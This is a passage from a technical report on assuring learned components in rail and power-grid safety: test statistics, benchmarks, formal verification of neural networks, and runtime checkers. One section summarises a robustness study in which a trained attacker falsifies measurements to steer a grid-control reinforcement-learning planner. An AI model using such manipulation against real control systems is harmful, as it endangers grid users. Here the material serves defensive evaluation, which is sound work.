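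The generator network is much easier to simulate because the physics of line flows is well understood. An engineer could draw a million load patterns at random, obtain a proposal for each, and calculate the flows. If none caused an overload, the overload rate would be below about 3 in a million at 95% confidence. At one proposal every five minutes, that limit would allow about one overload every three years. This bound applies only to the mixture of loads and outages that the engineer chose, and only if the grid model is accurate. A year of real operation gives 105,120 proposals, but these amount to far fewer independent tests because the load at 10:05 is nearly the same as at 10:00. A claim about every load needs a mathematical proof, which random tests can't replace.

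### RAIL-BENCH and what its scores mean

Railway suppliers have had no common test set comparable to those for self-driving cars. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (Bätz, Klasek and colleagues, 2026) introduces one with five tasks: finding the rails, detecting objects, marking vegetation, following several people through a video, and estimating the train's own movement from a camera. The team is from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research.

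The object and rail tasks share 2,500 pictures: 1,500 for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing. The vegetation task has 740 pictures. The tracking task uses four sequences of station approaches, and the movement task uses 50 sequences that cover 11.73 km, all in daylight. The researchers divided the still pictures geographically, so that no place appears in both training and test sets, and they keep the correct answers for the test pictures secret. Users upload their outputs to a server, which calculates the score. These are good precautions that a supplier's private test set often lacks.

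The researchers also avoided near-identical pictures by choosing every picture by hand. They note that an older dataset, FRSign, has 105,352 pictures but is effectively much smaller because successive frames repeat each other.

For objects, the benchmark uses average precision. A detector attaches a confidence score to each report. As the threshold for accepting reports falls, the detector finds more objects but usually raises more false alarms. Average precision summarises the share of correct reports across all these thresholds, on a scale from 0 to 100. The results below count a report as correct if its box and the labelled box have an intersection over union of at least 0.5:

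| Object | DINO-DETR, trained on general pictures | DINO-DETR, trained further on RAIL-BENCH |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 54.5 | 71.2 |
| Road vehicle | 31.5 | 45.5 |
| Bicycle | 11.2 | 15.3 |
| Train | 34.7 | 48.4 |

DINO-DETR, a published neural network for object detection, was the best of the models tested. The improvement in the last column shows how much railway pictures differ from ordinary ones, even for detecting people. The effect of training data was more extreme for vegetation. One network scored 0.1 out of 100 for low plants between the rails when trained on an older railway dataset that doesn't label plants on the track as vegetation, and 39.9 after training on RAIL-BENCH.

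The score of 71.2 for people combines misses and false alarms, so it doesn't mean that the detector misses 28.8% of them. A detector that found 71% of the people and never raised a false alarm would score about 71, as would one that found everyone but was wrong in 29 of every 100 reports at every threshold. On a train, the detector runs at one fixed threshold, and the safety case must report its misses and false alarms separately.

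The score also counts people in pictures, whether they are on the track or waiting on a platform, and regardless of whether the train could still stop. Bätz and colleagues chose more pictures from complicated scenes, such as stations and level crossings, so the mixture doesn't match normal service. This makes the benchmark better for comparing detectors but worse for estimating a failure rate. An assessor could reasonably treat a low score as a reason to doubt a detector, but a high score would not replace the 299 encounters.

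### From testing relays to testing neural networks

Grid operators already have a strict test for protective relays, the devices that disconnect a faulty line. In a type test, a laboratory examines a sample of one relay model, and the result applies to other units of the same design. The laboratory feeds the relay the voltages and currents of a fault and checks whether it trips and how quickly. The IEC 60255 standards set the requirements, and an outside body may assess whether the relay meets them.

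A few tests can tell an engineer a lot about a simple relay. If it should trip above 1,000 amperes, tests at 990 and 1,010 show whether the threshold is in the right place, and the written rule gives good reason to expect a trip at 2,000. A neural network has no such rule, so passing two tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves between or beyond those points.

Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, propose seven things that every study of a learned protection function should report. They apply the framework to PROTECT-90, a public set of simulated faults:

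| What to report | Case study |
|---|---|
| Protection objective | Identify the type of fault and locate it on the line |
| Physical system | One 90-kilovolt double line, 9,022 simulated episodes |
| Measurements | Synchronised voltages and currents from eight relays, without noise |
| Timing | Windows of 20 milliseconds, with a new one every 5 |
| Targets and valid samples | Ten fault types and "no fault begins here"; location only for windows in which a fault begins |
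| Training and validation | Five groups, with all windows from one episode in the same group |
| Results | Scores, patterns of error, robustness and computing time |

The 9,022 episodes produce 261,638 overlapping windows, so a random split of the windows would put pieces of the same fault into both training and test data. The rule on groups addresses this problem, which the video frames also have.

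Under these conditions, a simple neural network scored 0.991 out of 1 at identifying fault types. The score gives every class equal weight, so a program that always answered "no fault begins here" would score only about 0.09, even though it would be right for the 89.7% of windows in which no fault begins. Locating the fault was harder, with an average error of 10.2% of the line's length.

The location error depended heavily on how the researchers produced and selected the data. It rose to 19.7% when the network received measurements from only the two ends of one line, and to 24.4% when they imitated severe saturation of the current sensors. It was 12.3% when they trained the network on faults with higher electrical resistance and tested it on the lowest fifth of the range. A different model, based on decision trees, scored 0.745 on fault identification when a new window started every 5 milliseconds,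 and about 0.97 when the researchers cut the same faults into windows starting every 10 milliseconds.

The neural network located faults more accurately than the decision-tree model on clean data, but less accurately under severe sensor saturation. An operator who compared only their accuracy on clean data could therefore buy the model that performs worse under saturation.

All these experiments use one simulated dataset. Oelhaf and colleagues varied the measurements and the range of faults, but not the grid or the source of the data, so the results don't show how the models would perform on recordings from a real line. The data also contain no harmless disturbances, such as the current surge when a transformer switches on. The neural network raised a false alarm in 3 of 117,286 windows before a fault, but the researchers warn against treating this as the chance of a needless disconnection.

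The framework has no legal force and is not a certification procedure, but its list would improve a test report on the generator network. The supplier would have to state the outages, load range and measurement errors in the test cases. An auditor could then ask for a rerun with one meter reading 20 MW too low.

### Recognising a weak test report

Suppose a supplier reports that its obstacle detector achieved "99.8% accuracy on 50,000 pictures in all weather conditions, excluding invalid recordings" (the figures are invented). An auditor can check this claim with a few requests.

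Accuracy is calculated over all the test pictures, including those of empty track, so the auditor asks how many show a person. In this test, 1,000 of the 50,000 pictures do. An accuracy of 99.8% means 100 errors, and if all of them are missed people, the detector failed in 10% of the pictures that show a person.

Next, the auditor asks how many encounters there were and learns that there were 125. Even if the detector reported every person in time, 125 encounters can only support a claim that the miss rate is at most 2.4%, so the test was too small to support the 1% claim. The test did cover "all weather conditions", but only two encounters took place in fog, which is almost no evidence of how the detector performs there.

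The excluded recordings may matter most. The supplier removed three further encounters because the lens was dirty, and the detector had missed the person in each. Lenses also get dirty in service, so the auditor should count these misses unless the operating domain excludes dirty lenses and the train can recognise one. With them included, the detector missed 3 people in 128 encounters, which supports only a claim that the miss rate is at most about 6%.

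A stronger report would contain a plan dated before the test, the hash of the tested version, and a list of every encounter with its date, place, conditions and result, including those the supplier excluded. The auditor could use that list to recalculate the miss rate. Without the list, the 99.8% figure is not enough to support a conclusion about missed people.

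## Mathematical verification of learned planners

The claim about the generator network covers every load in a stated range, so tests alone can't establish it. A trained neural network is a fixed formula, so an engineer can try to calculate its highest possible output over the whole range.

### A proof for one generator

Suppose a generator can produce at most 60 MW and demand d varies between 0 and 100 MW. The generator should supply all the demand up to its limit and leave the rest to others, so the right output is min(d, 60). Training has produced a slightly different rule (all values are invented):

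p(d) = d − 0.9 × max(0, d − 60)

Up to 60 MW, the last term is zero and the output correctly equals demand. Above 60 MW, the rule simplifies to 0.1d + 54, which rises slowly when it should stay level. Replacing 0.9 with 1 would make the rule correct.

The rule therefore consists of two straight pieces. A straight line is always highest at one of its ends, so the engineer only has to calculate the output at the ends of each piece:

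| Demand | Proposed output | Above the limit by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | 0 MW | – |
| 60 MW | 60 MW | 0 MW |
| 100 MW | 64 MW | 4 MW |

These three calculations prove that no demand between 0 and 100 MW leads to a violation of more than 4 MW. If past demand never exceeded 80 MW, tests drawn from past records would show a violation of at most 2 MW, however many were run. The proof also identifies 100 MW as the demand that causes the worst case, so an auditor can run the rule at that demand and confirm the result of 64 MW.

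### From one neuron to a whole network

Many neural networks use the operation max(0, z), called a rectified linear unit or ReLU, in every neuron except those in the last layer. Each such neuron is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output of z. While no neuron switches between the two, the whole network is a linear formula, so the method for one generator would still work in principle. But 150 neurons have 2¹⁵⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 10⁴⁵, which is too many to check one by one.

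One solution is to turn the network into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the example, z = d − 60 lies between −60 and 40. Let h be the neuron's output and let b be 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. Three conditions describe the neuron exactly:

- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ 40b
- h ≤ z + 60(1 − b)

If b is 0, the conditions force h to be 0 and allow only demands up to 60 MW. If b is 1, they force h to equal z and allow only demands of 60 MW or more. A solver then finds the values of d, h and b that maximise the violation, d − 0.9h − 60. The largest violation is 4 MW. For a real network, the engineer writes these conditions for every neuron and adds the formulas for line flows.

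Bound propagation is faster but less exact. It starts with the range of the inputs and calculates a range for each layer in turn. In the example, h lies between 0 and 40, so the output can't exceed 100 − 0.9 × 0 = 100 MW. This bound is correct but nearly useless, because it combines a demand of 100 MW with a neuron that is off, and the two never occur together. A better version replaces the neuron with a straight line that never lies above it. Since h is always at least d − 60, the output is at most 0.1d + 54, which is at most 64 MW. This bound is exact, but in a larger network each line leaves a small error, and the errors build up from layer to layer.

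If the bound is too loose to settle the question, the verification program can split the problem in two, with a chosen neuron off in one part and on in the other, and calculate new bounds for each. It discards any part whose bound is within the limit and splits the rest again. This method, called branch and bound, ends when the program has proved the claim, found an input that disproves it, or run out of time, in which case the answer is "unknown".

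Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, according to *E-Globe* (2026), so no known method avoids explosive growth in computing time on the hardest cases. In branch and bound, each split can double the remaining work. *E-Globe* proposes a faster form of branch and bound that brackets the worst case between guaranteed bounds and results from actual inputs, and can stop when the gap between them is small enough.

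Another method uses a bound on how fast the output can change. The example rule's output never changes by more than 1 MW for each megawatt change in demand. If an engineer calculates the output at every whole number of megawatts and finds at most 64 MW, the output in between can't exceed 64.5 MW. A grid with hundreds of loads would have far too many points to calculate, so such a bound is more useful close to one known state of the grid. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) uses bounds of this kind to certify a neural network that predicts the effects of line outages.

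### The first guarantees for optimal power flow

*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) introduced worst-case guarantees for neural networks that propose generator outputs. In 2019, two of the team had verified networks that classify grid states as secure or insecure. For the generator problem, they used the "DC" simplification, which treats voltages as constant and makes line flows a linear function of outputs and loads, so the mixed-integer program stays linear too.

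They trained networks with three layers of 50 neurons for seven test grids, the largest with 300 buses (points where lines, generators or loads connect). Each load could vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. For each grid they compared the worst violation among 100,000 examples, including the training data, with the proven worst case. Four of the grids show the pattern, with all violations in megawatts and averaged over five networks:

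| Grid | Generator limits: worst in the data | Generator limits: proven worst case | Line limits: worst in the data | Line limits: proven worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 57 buses | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 buses | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 buses | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 118-bus grid, the worst line violation was almost 33 times as large as any in the data. For the 57-bus grid, a proof shows that no load in the range makes the network overload a line, which is the result an operator would want.

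The data did not include the worst cases because they lie at the edge of the input range. The 118-bus grid has 99 loads. If a violation occurs only when every load is in the top or bottom tenth of its range, sampling each load independently at random would produce one about once in 10⁶⁹ attempts.

Such a combination may never occur on a real grid, since neighbouring towns tend to use more electricity at the same times. An engineer can exclude it by adding linear restrictions to the input range, such as a limit on how much two towns' loads can differ. But the operator then has to show that the restriction always holds, and a factory closure or a local storm could break it.

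On a laptop, preparing the bounds took 3.4 minutes on average, and finding the worst violations took another 1.4 minutes. Proving how much more the proposals could cost than the cheapest solution was harder, because the program also had to contain the original optimisation problem. This proof and a related calculation of how far the proposals could be from the best outputs together took about 26 minutes for the 118-bus grid. For the grids with 162 and 300 buses, the solver had not finished after three hours.

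Venzke and colleagues saved time by setting 80% of the network's weights to zero during training. They also treated a neuron as permanently on or off if it never switched in the data, which applied to more than half of the neurons. An assessor should question the second shortcut. In the one-generator example, if the data contained no demand above 60 MW, the neuron would appear permanently off. Fixing b at 0 would confine the search to demands up to 60 MW, and the solver would report no violation. The shortcut is sound only if a separate bound shows that the neuron can't switch anywhere in the range.

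The proposed remedy for large worst-case violations was to train a network on a wider range of loads than it would handle in use. On three of the grids, networks trained on loads from 60% to 100% but checked only from 68% to 92% had less than a fifth of the original worst-case violations.

### Results for the full power flow equations

The simplified equations leave out the voltage limits. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) used the full equations on grids of 57 to 793 buses. Their networks have three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons. They also added a penalty to the training so that it reduced the calculated bound on the worst violation as well as the average error.

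One study compared two designs for a learned planner. In the first, a neural network proposes generator outputs and voltages at the generators, and a conventional program then calculates the state of the rest of the grid. That program works by repeated approximation, so the verification method can't follow the calculation through to the line flows. In the second, the neural network predicts the voltage at every bus and a formula gives the line flows, so the proof can cover all the limits.

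The table shows violations of the generators' active power limits for networks trained with the penalty. The unit is "per unit", and 1 normally stands for 100 MW in such test grids:

| Grid | Output network: worst of 5,000 tests | Output network: proven ceiling | Voltage network: worst of 5,000 tests | Voltage network: proven ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 1.31 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
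| 118 buses | 0.00 | 1.14 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 buses | 0.00 | 16.50 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 buses | 0.00 | 4.11 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

On the 793-bus grid, the output network broke no generator limit in 5,000 tests, but the proof ruled out only violations above about 411 MW, so the true worst case lies between zero and that figure. Giraud and colleagues stopped each search after 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the two larger ones, and they expect more computing time to lower some of the upper bounds.

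A ceiling can be extremely loose. For the voltage network trained without the penalty, the ceiling on the 793-bus grid was 3,820 per unit, or 382,000 MW on a grid with a total load of about 13,200 MW. Training with the penalty lowered the ceiling to 4.66, but the worst test result barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.76. Giraud and colleagues conclude that the network has learned the permitted solutions more precisely. Some of the improvement may instead come from the network being easier to bound, but the 5,000 tests can't show whether it does because they are likely to miss the worst cases. The penalty also lengthened training from about 20 hours to 28.

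Giraud and colleagues write that they verified all the operating limits, meaning that they calculated a guaranteed ceiling for every type of violation. Most of the ceilings are above zero. On the 57-bus grid, they proved that the voltage network's predicted state never overloads a line. On the 793-bus grid, however, a voltage could lie outside its permitted range by as much as 35% of its nominal value, and they accept that this may be too much for widespread use. They point out that an operator can cut a proposed generator output back to its limit. But another generator then has to supply the missing power, which changes the line flows, and nobody can set those directly.

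The voltage network's predictions also imply loads at each bus that do not quite match the real ones. On the 793-bus grid, the match for active power was 98.7% for the whole system but only 84.9% on average for individual loads. The proven line flows therefore belong to a different grid state from the one the operator would get. To guarantee the real line flows, an auditor would need a proof that includes the conventional program's calculation, which Giraud and colleagues name as future work.

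### Searching for bad cases without a proof

If a network is too large to verify, an engineer can still use optimisation to look for inputs that cause problems. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that propose which lines to switch off when there is a risk of wildfire. The exact calculation takes more than 15 hours on a 118-bus grid. The largest network has about 9.6 million parameters.

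The search varies the loads by up to 25%, along with the fire risk settings, to find the case in which customers lose the most power. It assumes that the control room responds to each switching decision by adjusting the generators as well as it can. In all 12 combinations of grid and network, the search found a worse case than 100 random samples did, with a loss of supply 1.1 to 3.6 times as large. Each search took 1 to 31 seconds.

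The true worst case is at least as bad as this result and may be worse, so the search can disprove a claim of safety but can't prove one. Some of the lost supply is also not due to the network, since the exact method would also cut off customers when the fire risk is high.

The comparison with random samples is flawed because it excluded some cases. On the 118-bus grid, some samples led the networks to switch off so many lines that the next program could not find a solution. Chevalier and colleagues attribute this to how they modelled the grid, and they discarded and replaced those samples. An operator's test that did the same might discard the cases that matter most.

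### What a proof assumes

A proof is only as reliable as its description of the network and the grid. The most obvious assumption is the range of inputs. If demand in the one-generator example rises to 120 MW, the rule proposes 66 MW, and the proof for demands up to 100 MW does not cover the extra 2 MW. The operator therefore has to detect when the grid leaves the proven range.

The grid model has to be right as well. Venzke and colleagues assume that all lines stay connected, so each outage needs its own proof. At five minutes each, the 3,000 single outages in the earlier example would take one computer about ten days, and the 4.5 million pairs about 43 years. The operator could use many computers, or prove only the outages that matter most and forbid the use of the neural network during the others. A wrong line rating in the model is harder to deal with because the proof will still succeed,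 with no sign of the error.

Measurement errors can also weaken the proof. Suppose the meter in the one-generator example can read up to 20 MW too high. At a true demand of 100 MW, the rule may receive a reading of 120 MW and propose 66 MW. An engineer can account for this error by letting the reading in the proof differ from the true demand by up to 20 MW, which raises the proven worst case from 4 to 6 MW. Someone must still justify the 20 MW limit, and it does not cover a meter that sends zeros after a fault.

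The control room must also run the same network that the engineer verified. A matching hash can confirm this, unless the supplier has converted the network to less precise numbers to make it faster. If the conversion stores 0.9 as 0.875, the rule proposes 65 MW at a demand of 100 MW, and the violation is 5 MW. The engineer should therefore verify the converted version.

Finally, the verification program may contain errors. If it reports a violation, an auditor can run the network on the input it reports and see whether the violation is real. A report that no violation exists is harder to check, and the simplest precaution is to repeat the proof with a different program. These assumptions can all fail in service, which is one reason to keep checking each of the planner's proposals before anyone acts on it.

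### Planners that learn by trial and error

Some planning components learn without solved examples. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Researchers have trained such planners to relieve overloaded power lines by changing how lines connect at substations.

Proofs are much harder for a planner because each action changes the situation in which it chooses the next. To prove that the grid will get through a day without a blackout, with one decision every five minutes, a verifier would need 288 linked copies of the neural network, with the grid's response between them. Research on the generator problem has not reached this stage either. Giraud and colleagues leave for future work even the simpler limits that connect one moment with the next, such as how quickly a generator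 can change its output.

Researchers therefore test these planners in simulators. *RL2Grid* (2025) provides a standard set of tasks designed with major transmission system operators. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) uses a benchmark from the European project AI4REALNET. A planner's average score on such tasks is weak evidence of how it will perform when data is false or missing.

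Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested this for AI4REALNET. They took a published planner for a simulated 14-bus grid and altered the measurements it received, while the grid itself stayed as it was. They ran 35 simulations of up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks at five minutes per step, and used three kinds of disturbance:

- **Random faults.** A measurement drops to zero or goes wrong by a random factor, for half an hour on average. The chance of a new fault at each step ranged from 20% to 100%.
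- **Calculated changes.** At every step, a program alters the measurements by up to 10% to make the planner's best action look less attractive. Earlier research had found that normal data checks in a control room can't detect changes of this size.
- **A trained attacker.** Another program learns by trial and error when to interfere and how. It can replace up to three measurements with zero or a very large number, or make changes of up to 10% that push the planner towards a particular action.

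In tests with random faults and calculated changes, the planner kept more than 90% of its normal reward and ran for more than 90% of the normal time before the grid failed, except when a new random fault occurred at every step. The calculated changes altered fewer than 2 actions in 1,000 steps.

The trained attacker altered about 53 actions in 1,000 steps, and both the reward and the time before a grid failure fell below 30% of normal. A tester who used only random faults and calculated changes would have called the planner robust. The planner sometimes recovered. In one run with the attacker, the grid took about 20 steps to return to its undisturbed state after one setback and about 200 steps, or almost 17 hours, after another.

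These figures come from one planner on a very small grid. A simple filter might have caught some of the attacker's zeros and very large numbers, and the simulation had no dispatcher who could reject a bad proposal, although the planner is meant to advise one. The results still show that the choice of disturbance can decide the outcome of a robustness test.

Tjhay and colleagues relate some of their measures to an ISO/IEC standard on formal methods for neural networks. One is "stability", whether the output stays the same when the input varies, and another is "reachability", which here means whether the planner can keep the grid out of a failed state. They measured both in a limited number of simulations, without proving either mathematically. They also set no pass marks, but propose developing a way to choose them with decision-makers. The AI Act sets none either, so an assessor would have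 no agreed figure to compare the 30% with.

Changes to the grid's layout are a further difficulty. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, lists adapting planners to unseen grid configurations among the questions for future research. Good results on one layout are therefore weak evidence that a planner will work on the same grid after a substation is added.

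A planner that reschedules delayed trains would raise similar problems. The interlocking prevents collisions whatever the planner proposes, so the main risks are long delays and deadlock, in which trains block one another and none can move. An engineer can define deadlock precisely, but even a line with 30 places where trains can pass, and two choices at each, has about a billion possible plans. The AI4REALNET tests would carry over more easily than a proof. A tester could give the planner a position for one train that is two minutes behind its true one, or leave the train out of the data, and measure how much the total delay grows.

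### Why nobody can prove that the track is clear

Verification needs a stated set of inputs and a formula that the output must satisfy for every input in that set. For the obstacle detector, the set would have to contain every picture that shows a person on the track. Nobody can specify this set, because no formula defines a person in an image.

Using the set of all possible pictures doesn't help. The set is easy to define, since each pixel ranges from black to white, but it includes both pictures of empty track and pictures of people, which require different outputs.

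For one photograph of a person, a verifier might show that a detector still reports the person if every pixel changes by up to 2% (an invented figure). Venzke and colleagues distinguish such local certificates from guarantees over the whole range of inputs. If the person takes one step to the left, many pixels change by far more than 2%, and the certificate no longer applies. Certificates for 1,000 photographs cover only those scenes with slight changes in brightness or noise, and leave out almost everything else that could appear on the railway line.

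Even a perfect definition of the pictures would not be enough, because the claim is about the track and the detector only receives a picture. If a person is lying behind a signal cabinet, the camera may record exactly the same pixels as it would with nobody there. The detector then gives the same output in both cases, and no proof about the detector can distinguish them. An engineer can state in megawatts how far a meter reading may differ from the true load and include that error in a proof, but no comparable number describes how far a picture may differ from the track.

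The supplier can still prove properties of the equipment that receives the detector's reports, for example that the brake computer applies the brakes whenever a report places a person within 600 metres. Tests with real encounters are needed to establish whether the detector sends that report.

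## Evidence from independent checks around the model

A checker is a simpler component that tests a learned component's output and blocks or replaces it when it breaks a rule. For example, a neural network may propose generator settings while a separate program calculates the resulting line flows and rejects any proposal that would overload a line. The control room can then use the network even though nobody has proved it safe. Engineers wrote the checker's rules, so an auditor can examine it with the ordinary methods for safety software. How much the checker helps depends on which harms its rules cover and whether it can fail for the same reason as the model.

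### Finding an answer and checking it

Many problems are harder to solve than to check. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference in a safety design for self-driving cars. Safety depends only on a "trusted base", and everything outside it may fail without causing an accident. The base is meant to be small because proofs take so much work. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system with about 10,000 lines of code, needed roughly 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years to verify it. Aircraft makers use a similar idea. The Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a simpler one, derived from the 747, that keeps the aircraft within the older design's limits.

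A checker for perception is harder to build because it has to know what is on the road. Jackson and colleagues want it to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent accidents in a wide range of conditions. They argue that a checker with its own simplified view of the road can't do all three. If it brakes only when at least a tenth of its lidar readings come from something close, it can miss a motorcycle, but with a much lower threshold it will brake for snowflakes. A program that can tell snow from motorcycles would probably be too complex to verify.

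In one design, the learned component must supply evidence that the path ahead is clear. A lidar reading from a distant point shows that nothing blocked the laser pulse before it got there, so enough readings across the path rule out any obstacle above a certain size. The checker only has to confirm that the readings are dense enough. To rule out a person half a metre wide at 556 metres, the braking distance from 120 km/h, the readings must be no more than about 0.05 degrees apart. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the learned component can leave some out but can't invent any. If a dark coat reflects nothing, it leaves a gap in the readings, and the checker does not report the path as clear.

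### CLEARSY's safety controller

The French company CLEARSY applied this idea to trains in a study for UIC, the International Union of Railways. Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, describes how the design works:

1. A neural network receives a picture from one camera and proposes the path of the track.
2. A safety controller, which contains no learned component, looks for rails along the proposed path in a picture from another camera.
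3. It checks that the path fits parallel rails 1,435 millimetres apart, with possible curves and slopes.
4. It calculates the distance to the end of the path and reports it as free track. If it can't confirm a free track, it reports zero.

The main safety property, P1, is that the reported distance must always be shorter than the actual free distance. The argument for P1 depends on four other claims: a path that the controller accepts is free (P2), the distance formulas are correct, the program implements them without errors, and the computer runs the program correctly.

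None of these properties depends on the neural network. If the network mistakes a hedge for the track, the controller should find no rails there and report zero. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) concludes that safety relies solely on the controller. By this argument, a poor network delays the train without endangering it. The developers trained the network on only 650 pictures from a train simulation game and reached about 90% accuracy. *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025) reports that engineers are developing the controller with the B method, which lets them prove that a program meets its specification. The work is a proof of concept and does not address the full certification process.

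A mathematical proof can cover the formulas and the program, but not P2, which is a claim about what a free track looks like. Henon justifies P2 by stating that nothing else in front of a train can look like two parallel lines 1,435 millimetres apart. This is convincing for a car parked across the rails, but less so for a person between them.

A controller that checks only the rails could miss a person on the track. For example, a camera might be 2.5 metres above the centre of a straight track, with a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide standing midway between the rails, 100 metres ahead. The line of sight to a point on either rail D metres away passes the person 0.72 × 100/D metres from the centre of the track. It misses the person while this distance exceeds 0.25 metres, so both rails remain visible up to about 287 metres. If the neural network proposed a path past the person,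 the controller could report 287 metres of free track. A person lying lengthwise between the rails would hide neither rail. P1 would then be false even if every proof about the program were correct.

An assessor should therefore test P2 with real obstacles. The controller could also examine the space between and beside the rails, but it would then face much of the original problem of recognising obstacles. Henon recommends the method for problems that are easier to verify than to solve. Finding rails along a proposed line meets that condition, but ruling out a person on the track may not.

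### Interlocking and contingency checks

Planning components meet the condition more easily, and railways and grids already have suitable checkers. Suppose a learned dispatcher, which reorders trains after a delay, requests a route onto a single track while another train approaches from the far end. The interlocking rejects the request because it conflicts with the route already set. Train protection then stops any train that goes beyond the section it has permission to enter. An assessor can accept this argument that the trains will not collide without knowing how the dispatcher chooses its plans.

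The assessor still has to check that the dispatcher can't operate signals or points in any other way, for example through the commands that let staff bypass a failed track sensor. The interlocking can protect a track crew only if someone has blocked the section, so the dispatcher must not be able to remove that block.

For the generator network, the checker first calculates the flow f on every line. It then considers contingencies, such as the loss of one line. In the simplified equations, the flow on line l after line k fails is

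fₗ + Dₗₖ × fₖ

where Dₗₖ is the share of line k's flow that moves to line l. Engineers can calculate it from the layout of the grid. The proposal passes if every result is within the line's rating.

Suppose two identical lines connect towns A and B, each rated at 200 MW, and a proposal sends 240 MW from A to B. Each line carries 120 MW, which is within its rating. If one fails, its flow shifts to the other, which then carries 120 + 120 = 240 MW, 20% above its rating. The proposal therefore passes the ordinary flow check but fails the contingency check. A grid with 3,000 lines needs about nine million such sums, which a computer can finish in the five minutes between proposals. The check covers only the load at that moment, not the full range of loads that a proof in advance has to cover.

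The auditor can examine the checker's equations, line ratings and list of outages, and can test it with a proposal it should reject. If the checker is also part of the real-time assessment, TOP-010 already requires the operator to have criteria for the checker's quality.

A more serious weakness arises when the checker and the neural network share measurements. In the earlier example with a single 200 MW line, suppose town B needs 300 MW but its meter shows 280. The neural network proposes 200 MW from A and 80 MW from B, and the checker approves because it reads the same meter. If the generator at A supplies the missing 20 MW, the line carries 220 MW, which exceeds its limit. The auditor should ask which measurements the checker shares with the neural network and how the operator would notice a false measurement.

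The operator also needs a fallback for rejected proposals. If the conventional calculation takes longer than five minutes, the control room may have to keep the previous schedule, which may no longer suit the load. The auditor should ask to see a test of this case.

### Safe plans that still cause harm

These checkers do not prevent every kind of harm. The earlier proposal that cost €450 an hour more than necessary would pass every flow check, and an interlocking will allow a dispatcher to hold a full train for an hour.

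Decisions that are each safe can also lead to a poor position. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) points out that actions now change which actions are possible later. Suppose demand will rise by 100 MW in the next 20 minutes, but the running generators can together add only 15 MW every five minutes (invented figures). They will be 40 MW short, although every schedule so far has passed the flow and contingency checks. The operator must then start expensive reserve plant or, if there is none, disconnect customers. On a railway, a learned dispatcher can similarly bring trains to deadlock through a series of safe moves.

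The operator can extend the checker to look ahead, for example by requiring enough reserve for the next hour. The operator can assess the remaining delay and cost by comparing the planner's average results with those of the conventional method on past days.

### When the detector reports nothing

When the generator network makes a mistake, a checker can examine the numbers it produces, but an obstacle detector that misses a person gives the same output as it would for an empty track. *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, by Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at the French railway safety authority, makes a similar point about staff, who can't question a warning that never appears. To catch a missed person, a checker therefore needs either positive evidence that the track is clear or information from another source.

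A stored image of the empty track can provide an independent check. CLEARSY (2026) describes a radar system for the light rail shuttle ECOTRAIN that scans a section of track, compares the result with a reference radar image, and signals to trains whether the section is free before they reach it. The system doesn't have to recognise the obstacle, so it may detect a sofa as readily as a person. But harmless changes can also look like obstacles. *RailVQA* (2026) notes that early camera systems based on comparing images often raised too many false alarms. CLEARSY gives no figures for misses or false alarms, and an assessor would need both, including results with snow and tall grass.

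A map can also help software dismiss false reports, but may lead it to dismiss correct ones too. If the map shows a signal post, the software might dismiss a report of a person standing beside it. Similarly, a train that discards a correct report of a stop signal may drive past the signal. In the simulations of *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), a certificate checker monitors the train's perception system, and a separate safety shield monitors the decisions based on its output. The perception system processes real images during the simulation, so a tester could use a similar set-up to count how often a checker rejects correct reports, and the safety case should state that figure.

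Out-of-distribution detection means looking for inputs that differ from the training data. One method measures how far a neural network's internal values for a new picture are from its values for training pictures. If the distance is too large, the train can slow down. This would be useful when a detector trained without fog encounters it. Boucault and colleagues expect the safety demonstration to guarantee that nobody uses a learned component outside its approved conditions, and this detection could support that guarantee.

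But the detector can also miss people in familiar pictures. If the labelling staff overlooked people in dark clothing at dusk, a new picture of such a person will resemble the training data and may trigger no warning. The auditor should ask what share of the detector's misses the warning caught. Suppose the detector missed 40 people in a test, and the warning caught all 30 misses in fog but none of the 10 at dusk. The warning would have caught only 75% of the misses, even if it flagged every foggy picture. The train also needs a rule for how many warnings should slow it down, because at ten pictures a second, a false warning in 1% of pictures means 360 false warnings an hour.

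### Two channels that miss the same person

Thomas and Conrad include parallel, dissimilar learned components among the measures that can compensate for the weaknesses of a single one. Suppose a camera channel misses 1% of people on the track, a lidar channel misses 5%, and the train brakes if either reports someone. The chance that both miss is

P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses, given that the camera misses)

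If the channels are independent, the second factor is 5% and the result is 0.05%. If the lidar misses 40% of the people the camera misses, the result is 0.4%, eight times as high. In 10,000 encounters, the expected numbers are:

| | Independent channels | Lidar misses 40% of the camera's misses |
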